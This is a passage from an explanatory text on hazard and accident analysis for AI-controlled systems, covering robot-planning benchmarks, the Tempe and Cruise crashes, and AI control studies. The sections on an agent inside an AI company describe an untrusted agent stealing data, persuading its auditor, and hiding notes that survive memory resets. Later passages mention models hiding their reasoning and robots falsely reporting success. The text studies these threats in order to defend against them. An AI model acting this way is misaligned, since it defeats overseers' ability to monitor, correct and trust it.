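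The other six models averaged between 26% and 39%, and only Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 38.5%, did better than GPT-4o. The most useful result, from comparing the first and fourth rows, is that GPT-4o usually obeyed a written safety rule but rarely inferred one. Hazard analysis produces such written rules, so a team can put its results directly into the model's instructions. GPT-4o still broke a stated rule about one time in ten, so rules that prevent serious harm also need a check outside the model.

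The design around the model also affects safety. Average safety ranged from 27.8% to 47.4% across five existing designs that all used GPT-4o. SafeMindAgent's 71.9% is probably optimistic for a new setting, because its safety knowledge came from 300 tasks in the same benchmark. The test excluded those tasks, but the remaining ones probably resemble them. The judge was also a language model, GPT-4, from the same family as the model under test.

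### Better planners are not always safer planners

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) check plans with an ordinary program instead of a judge. Each task in their benchmark, DESPITE, includes formal rules for when an action is dangerous. For example, putting a knife on a table is dangerous if a child is nearby, but putting it in a closed drawer is safe. The model receives the fact about the child but not the rule. The program then checks whether the model's plan works and whether any of its actions are dangerous under the rules.

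DESPITE contains 12,279 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues ran 23 models on 1,044 of the harder ones. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, with 81.4% of its workable plans avoiding danger. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also among the five best planners, avoided danger in 48.2% of its workable plans.

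To separate planning ability from awareness of danger, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a model's plan avoided danger whether or not the plan would work. The share of tasks that a model completes safely is then close to a simple product:

completed safely ≈ plan works × plan avoids danger

Among the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size came with 26.8 percentage points more planning ability but only 4.5 points more danger avoidance. Between the Llama models with 3 billion and 405 billion parameters, the share of workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, and danger avoidance from 41.4% to 52.0%. By the formula, the share of tasks completed safely rises from 0.2% to about 27%. But the share of plans that work and are dangerous also rises, from 0.3% for the small model, because its plans hardly ever worked, to about 25% for the large one.

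Safety does not reliably improve with capability. Three proprietary reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, avoided danger in 71% to 81% of tasks, compared with 38% to 57% for the open-source models. Reasoning alone does not explain the difference, since open-source reasoning models stayed below 57%. Something in the proprietary models' training probably helped, but their developers have not published enough detail to identify it.

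These models date from November 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Zhang and colleagues also chose the 1,044 tasks because other runs had shown they were difficult, so the failure rates are higher than a robot would have on everyday jobs. But the task descriptions were unusually tidy, whereas a real hospital ward offers many irrelevant actions. When the researchers added such actions to 50 tasks, the share completed safely fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points.

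### STPA on an agent inside an AI company

The people and software around a language model can also affect how dangerous it is. Mylius used STPA to study them in a company that gives an AI agent research work without knowing whether it can trust the agent. A control program sends the agent's work to a weaker but trusted model, a second copy of the agent and a human auditor. A separate team can shut everything down.

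Mylius focused on one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property, and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. In one scenario, the team notices an attempt to send out data but delays the shutdown because the project is urgent and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the control program resets the agent's memory but never checks that the reset worked. The agent could also persuade the auditor to approve suspicious work, or keep notes in ordinary files that survive a reset.

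An analyst can find all four without understanding the model's weights. The failed reset is a familiar problem, since the inspection robot in *Safe-ROS* also recorded that it had stopped even though it had no wheel feedback to confirm this.

The analysis identified causes that a published safety case sketch for the same arrangement had not made explicit. That sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The example therefore shows that STPA is usable here, but not that it is better than the alternatives.

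### What three methods found, and what they left out

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a similar case, an agent that writes code inside an AI company. They consider control lost when people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed a generic company from public documents and analysed it with three methods.

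Their STPA control structure is simpler than Mylius's, with a safety oversight team and a software engineer who both have authority over an agent that changes the company's code. The analysis lists eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match the model's real abilities and an agent that works faster than its overseers can react. In one unsafe control action, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful.

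Delay could easily cause this. In their reconstruction, a human reviewer sees a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take another 180 actions in that time. This is the same problem as in the survey boat example, except that a code repository is at risk instead of a ferry.

The second method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is used to find gaps in an early description of a system. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to published safety policies and related documents. They found no named person or team responsible for four important actions, including pausing or restricting a model. The documents named someone who could allow temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody who could cut deployment back. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have such people and not mention them.

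FRAM, the third method, produced four patterns in which ordinary work gradually weakens control:

- Staff loosen several safeguards a little at a time, all in the same direction, because they are under the same pressure to save time.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitors remain tuned to the old one.
- Code and tests written by the agent accumulate until they become the standard for judging its new code.
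- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check the code against the explanation instead of judging it independently.

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM because STPA looks for gaps in the designed controls, while FRAM shows how sound controls can weaken over time. The two methods overlap in practice, since the team's STPA scenarios include overseers who gradually stop reacting to warnings. A more serious limitation is that FRAM assumes people and machines are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. It also assumes that technology behaves consistently, which the researchers could not assume for a language model.

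All three analyses describe how companies say the work should be done. FRAM in particular depends on observing how people actually do it. Without those observations, Carlucci and colleagues could not confirm that any of the patterns occur, and they declined to rank the hazards by severity or likelihood.

### Using one language model to check another

Language models also did part of the analysis in these studies. Carlucci and colleagues had one model write about 250 loss scenarios and a second copy of it group them into roughly 30 types. They checked the scenarios but warn that the model may have skewed what they considered. ARGOS and SafeGate depend on a language model to find hazards. Mylius expects language models to do more of this work because a structured method divides it into small tasks that are easier to hand over to them.

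For safety, the share of real hazards that an analyst finds matters more than the share of the analyst's suggestions that are correct. A reviewer can delete a wrong suggestion but has nothing to correct when a hazard is missing from the analysis.

Most of the published figures measure how often a model's output is useful or correct. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several. Diemert and Weber found that 64% of a model's answers contained something useful. In a test of four leading models on HAZOP, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. About half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed expert correction. Newer models may be more accurate, but none of these figures measures how many hazards the models overlooked.

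Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, come closer to measuring the second rate. They built a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, then applied STPA to the tool itself. They derived 29 principles, 21 for the analysis the tool writes and eight for the surrounding system, such as logging every call to the model. They then counted how many of these principles different models recovered when analysing the tool's design. A pair of strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight system principles. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the analysis principles and three of the system principles.

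The strong pair's good result was scored against an answer key taken from an STPA of the same class of tool. The key omits any hazard that this STPA overlooked, so a model loses no marks for missing it. The scoring program also searches for characteristic words, so a passing mention counts as much as a careful analysis. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that such things are difficult to measure. In an early experiment, coverage jumped to 100%, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the work with fixed settings.

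One very good idea in the tool is to have ordinary software create an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a combination by accident. The entries do not supply the contexts, though, so the tool could still miss something like the tug's tow cable.

Siddique is more concerned about how the model's draft affects the engineer who reads it. The draft suggests what kinds of hazard to look for, and checking it, which Siddique estimates takes 60% to 70% of the effort, leaves less time to look for others. Engineers may also doubt a hazard that the model did not mention, and managers may shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes. This is a theory with estimated values, not a measurement of safety engineers at work.

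Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and a model finds 50%. If they work separately and their misses are independent, together they find 85%:

1 − (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85

If the engineer reads the model's draft first and then finds only 40% of what it missed, the total is 70%:

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.70

If the engineer finds only 40% of the hazards missing from the model's draft, the draft has added nothing, and if the engineer finds fewer, it has made the analysis worse. It is therefore better for engineers to finish their own analysis before they see the model's. They can then merge the two, or ask the model what they missed.

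Independence is hardest to defend when a language model analyses a robot that another language model controls. Both may have learned from similar text, so if the planner leaves a knife near a child, the checker may also miss the hazard. A checker from a different developer might help, but many models scored low in *SafeMind*, which suggests that some blind spots are common. Language models used as judges in such studies have weaknesses too. In the ARGOS study, a language model scored scenarios about 1.5 points higher than people did. For hidden risks, it also preferred the repetitive step-by-step scenarios to the plain ones, which people had ranked higher.

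A fairer test would resemble the US aviation trial of STPA. Researchers would give a model the design of a real robot, withhold the robot's accident records and count how many of the recorded causes the model found. They would have to choose accidents that became public after the model was trained, because otherwise it might reproduce the causes from its training data.

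## Investigating a mishap caused by an adaptive controller

The accuracy of accident records depends on the investigations behind them. Investigators usually build a timeline, test which events affected the outcome, and then look for the conditions that made those events likely. This is harder when the controller learns, because its behavior may have changed by the time they examine it.

### From the loss back to its causes

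In 2006, Comair Flight 5191 crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, because it took off from the wrong runway, which was too short. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* presents an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, who found no failure in the aircraft. The crew taxied to runway 26 instead of runway 22 and began the take-off without comparing the runway's heading with their compass.

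The counterfactual test asks whether the loss would still have happened if one thing had been different. A compass check would probably have revealed the mistake, so its absence is a causal factor. The test also counts too many things as causal factors. For example, the crash would not have happened if the airline had cancelled the flight. Investigators therefore concentrate on things that someone was responsible for controlling. The test can also miss a cause that had a backup, like the suppressor in Ko's robot example.

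The contributing conditions explain the crew's error. Construction had changed the taxi route, but their airport chart did not show the change. Comair had not passed on a notice it received about the airport. It was dark, the two runways looked alike from where the aircraft stood, and one tired controller was doing two jobs. An investigation that stopped at "pilot error" would have left most of these conditions in place for the next crew.

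Researchers ask similar questions about driverless cars, such as whether a strong steering manoeuvre could have prevented an accident (*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, 2022). *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a Tesla that braked hard because its Autopilot recognised a stop sign on a roadside billboard. Replaying the drive without the billboard would test that explanation, but nobody can remove every billboard, so the recognition software is what needs fixing. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) aims to automate causal analysis from recordings of accidents.

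### CAST step by step

Analysts use CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the accident-analysis counterpart of STPA, to find out why the controls that should have prevented a loss did not work. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Davison, 2025) applies it to a health system that used scores from a learned model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Black patients in the programme were much sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that the model underestimated Black patients' needs.

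1. Assemble the basic facts. The loss was harm to patients, and the hazard was that the system did not enrol people at high risk. The timeline starts when developers trained the model on insurance claims to predict future costs. Hospitals then enrolled patients above the 97th percentile automatically and referred those above the 55th for evaluation.
2. Draw the control structure as it existed. It included the patients, the model, the doctors, the administrators who approved the model and the engineers who trained it.
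3. Examine each controller. Analysts record what it was responsible for, how it contributed to the loss, and why. The engineers used cost as a stand-in for medical need because they had no better measure and knew little about the social context. Some groups use fewer medical services than they need, so their costs understate how ill they are.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole. Nobody received feedback on how well the model worked in use, and the doctors and administrators did not know how it assigned its scores.
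5. Create an improvement programme. Walsh and colleagues recommend predicting a different measure, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing anonymised results so that others can spot a disparity. They also suggest giving doctors more of the decision, but warn that this works only if the doctors do not share the model's bias.

The third step usually takes the most thought, because a safer choice is easy to see afterwards. Leveson suggests writing down what each person knew at every important event, which shows why their decisions made sense to them. She also wants someone to check that the recommendations were carried out and worked. Before a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, eleven such valves had stuck open at other plants in nine years.

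CAST does not need special accident categories for AI. Walsh and colleagues examined 100 AI incidents and found the same seven losses and 14 hazards recurring, none specific to AI. A common cause of injury and damage was a machine, usually a mobile one, failing to keep a minimum distance from something.

### When the software "worked as trained"

The health system's model predicted costs, as its developers had trained it to do. Investigators who stopped at that finding would have described the software correctly without helping any of the patients. Investigators also need to ask who chose the training data or the reward, what the system has learned since its release, and who let it act on that learning.

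With a controller that learns in service, the accident itself can destroy the evidence. In the freight yard, the driverless truck's reward estimate for taking a blind corner at full speed had crept up to 6.06, just above the 6 for slowing down. If it then hits someone, it receives a reward of −5,000 and the estimate becomes:

6.06 + 0.1 × (−5,000 − 6.06) ≈ −495

Investigators who test the truck that afternoon will see it slow down at the corner almost every time.

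Even with the right version, a replay may not reproduce the controller's action. If the accident depended on four of Soar's random choices, each among three equally good operators, a replay without the original random seed would make the same choices once in 81 attempts (3^4) on average. Slight differences in timing can also change which readings reach working memory before a decision. Twenty replays without an accident would therefore be as inconclusive as the delivery drone's 20 successful flights.

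A recording is also useful only until the agent acts differently in the replay than it did in the mishap. If the truck brakes in the replay but did not brake in the yard, the recorded images no longer match what its camera would have seen. From then on, investigators need a simulator, and their conclusions depend on how realistic it is.

### What to preserve

An investigation of the truck would need the following evidence:

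| Evidence | What it helps to establish | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data with times | Whether the agent's beliefs were true | The recorder keeps only the list of detected objects |
| Working memory, including substates | What the agent believed and which options it was comparing | Someone switches the truck off |
| Rules, reward estimates, stored facts and network weights, with version numbers | Which controller acted | Further learning or an update overwrites them |
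| Random seeds and the order in which inputs arrived | Whether a replay repeats the original choices | Nobody logged them |
| Learning history | When the agent acquired a rule, and from what situation | The log contains only the latest rules |
| Commands, their source and the machine's response | Whether the agent, a person or another device gave the command | The log contains only speed and position |
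| The hazard analysis, approvals and supervision records | Why people expected the truck to be safe | Staff leave, or managers replace the documents |

Soar's episodic memory is not enough for the second row, because it leaves out substates. For the learning history, developers can store each release once, then log and number every change the controller learns after it. Investigators could then reconstruct the truck's controller as it was at noon from, for example, release 4 and its first 212 learned changes.

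Once any injured people are safe, the yard should stop the truck from learning and block software updates, then copy its memory before cutting the power. If the fleet shares what it learns, the yard should do the same for the other trucks. Investigators also need the hazard analysis. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's book, explains that safe designs often become unsafe when a change violates the assumptions behind them. Investigators can identify such a change only if someone recorded those assumptions.

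An accident off California in June 2025 shows why investigators need to know the source of a command. According to Marine Technology News' *IMAS Technology Mitigates Risks for USVs* (2025), an article promoting a boat-safety product, a US Navy unmanned boat, apparently under tow, received an unintended engine command, accelerated and capsized the towboat. Rescuers recovered the captain, and the Navy paused the exercise to investigate. Investigators could use a record of the engine's speed to confirm that the boat accelerated, but not to determine whether a person, the software or an electrical fault caused it.

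### Tempe, 2018: 5.6 seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving at about 44 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. This table summarizes the record in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

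| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path for her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Treated her as stationary after each change |
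| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and did not brake until afterwards. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

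The repeated return to "stationary" is a fault in belief maintenance, which means keeping track of the reasons for each belief and withdrawing it when those reasons no longer hold. When the label changed from "vehicle" to "bicycle", the software correctly dropped any prediction that depended on the old label. But it also stopped using the object's earlier positions measured by the sensors, which were still valid whatever the object was. Without those positions, it had no past movement from which to predict a path. In 2.6 seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane.

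The survey boat had the opposite fault. Its agent kept a conclusion about the ferry after the facts supporting that conclusion had changed. A Soar agent could easily repeat Uber's mistake. If an inference rule lists the past positions of anything labelled "vehicle", Soar removes the list when the label changes. Programmers can avoid this by attaching the positions to the object instead of to its label.

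### Why removing one cause would not have been enough

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked at up to its limit of 7 metres per second squared only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually.

Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because the software would still not have braked hard just to soften the impact. Changing that rule as well would have helped only to a limited extent, because Uber had also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second squared per second.

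The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. It was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and already slowing by about 1 metre per second squared. If its brakes had responded at once and built up at the permitted rate, its speed after *t* seconds would have been:

v = 19.3 − t − 2.5t²

The vehicle would have reached her after about 1.27 seconds, at 31 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. The three design choices had overlapping effects, so a test that changes only one understates its importance.

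The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Uber did this because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sources of commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved both problems and left the system on.

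The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the software version in the car and describes a simulation in which Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version. Uber reported that the newer software would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash. The simulation does not isolate the effect of the lost tracking history, because the newer version also allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk and included other changes. A more informative test would have restored only the tracking history in the software the car was running.

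### The operator and the company

The operator looked down six seconds before impact and didn't look up until one second before it. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent 34% of the driving time looking towards where she kept the phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

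The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber automated test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address their overreliance on the automation as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's unsafe crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

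A CAST analysis would start with why the design depended so heavily on one person staying alert while a machine did the driving, rather than with the operator's conduct. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. This operator had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A camera faced her, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Uber knew that operators were breaking its phone policy, because it had caught 18 of them in less than a year.

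The organisation had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. It trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, yet its software did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian might intend to cross there. A proper hazard analysis would probably have found that mismatch. These failings do not excuse the operator for watching television at the wheel, but replacing the operator would not have changed the job or the software.

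### San Francisco, 2023: a second forgotten pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned.

The taxi had begun tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her, but it could no longer track her continuously after the Nissan struck her. It braked for an unidentified obstacle, then classified the impact as a side collision. It was designed to pull over after such a collision, and started to do so a twentieth of a second after stopping. It stopped again only because a wheel was slipping, and did not recognise that anyone was underneath.

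Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash, identified no hardware or software failure. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found: the taxi incorrectly identified the woman's location, the part of the vehicle that had hit her, and its own location. All three are flaws in the taxi's process model. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed approval from the remote assistance staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over by then.

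The first video the taxi sent lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. Remote staff in Arizona seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out early the next morning. According to Cruise, California's vehicle regulator suspended the company's driverless permits partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting that day.

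Investigations that a company pays for also have limits. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm Cruise hired also had GM as a client, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman notes that safety engineering practices were outside the scope of the reports. In Tempe, Uber supplied much of the evidence and one of its managers belonged to the NTSB's automation group, but investigators could compare Uber's data with data from separate recorders that Volvo had built into the car.

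### What an agent's own account is worth

Investigators need to check people's accounts of an accident. The Tempe operator told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction for the previous 19 minutes.

A Soar agent's trace can be a better record than a witness's account because it lists the rules that fired to produce a command and the working-memory elements they matched. If the agent drives a truck into a lane full of workers, for example, the trace may show that a chunk (a learned rule) made the agent prefer that lane because it was shorter.

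The trace does not show that the lane was full of people, so investigators still need the camera images. They also have to look for rules that should have fired but did not. In this case, the chunk had bypassed the rule that rejects occupied lanes.

A language model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than a trace because the model generates it as text, and its choice of action can depend on things the text does not mention. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. An explanation requested after the accident is weaker still, because the model composes it from whatever records it receives. The household robots that reported success after failed swaps could have given a confident but false account of those failures.

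Investigators can test a stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. Suppose the hospital robot's model writes that the right-hand corridor is crowded, and the robot turns left and hits a trolley. Investigators could replay the decision 20 times with the corridor crowded and 20 times with it empty. If the robot turns left 18 times in the first set and 17 in the second, the crowd probably made little difference. If it turns left only three times when the corridor is empty, the stated reason is much more credible. The test requires the version of the model that was running at the time of the collision, so a hospital that uses a model over the internet needs an agreement that the supplier will keep old versions.

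### Human error in a machine

Models of human thought have helped investigators explain accidents that might otherwise have been blamed on "operator error". Miller and Shattuck (2005), in *Applying a Dynamic Model of Situated Cognition to the Investigation of Mishaps*, link a system's technology to what people perceive and understand, and apply their model to the 2001 collision between the US submarine Greeneville and a Japanese ship. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, use the perceptual cycle, in which expectations guide a person's actions, the actions bring new information, and the information changes the expectations. They model the decisions a British military drone's operators made before a landing accident in 2018, and the decisions they should have made.

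Comparing actual and proper decisions in this way suits a Soar agent well because investigators can read the agent's beliefs from a log instead of reconstructing them from interviews. Some categories of human error also have rough counterparts in such an agent. A lapse is a failure of memory, which resembles the loss of tracking history in Tempe. A mistake is a bad plan carried out correctly, such as following a chunk where it does not fit. Of the influences on human behaviour that Leveson lists, training and poor tools apply fairly directly to a machine, and a reward function works somewhat like an incentive, but lack of sleep does not apply.

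Even when the controller is a person, assigning an error to a category explains little about a mishap. Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, notes that safety professionals have attributed 70% to 80% of aviation accidents to human error. Stringfellow argues that designers must prevent errors, not just classify them, and criticises methods that make individuals look culpable.

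The greater danger with a machine is that the wrong party looks culpable. Koopman fairly describes the Cruise taxi as behaving as though it had forgotten the pedestrian. But an official finding on the Tempe crash that said only that the car "forgot" would obscure the fact that Uber designed the software to ignore an object's history after its label changed. Forgetting is more literal in ACT-R, where a fact can become harder to retrieve as its activation falls, but developers still chose to control a machine with that mechanism.

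*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) applies psychological concepts to the people and organisations behind the Tempe car. It considers biases such as the tendency to look for technical solutions while ignoring the social setting. This use of psychology is easier to defend, because managers and engineers do have biases, and a company can change how they make decisions.

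Investigators can use words such as "forgot" or "habit" for a machine if they also identify the mechanism and the decision that allowed it. If the truck turned into the crowded lane because of a chunk it had learned at night, "habit" describes the behaviour quite well. The finding should also identify the chunk, the safety check it bypassed, and the people who approved a release in which new chunks could affect lane choice without review.
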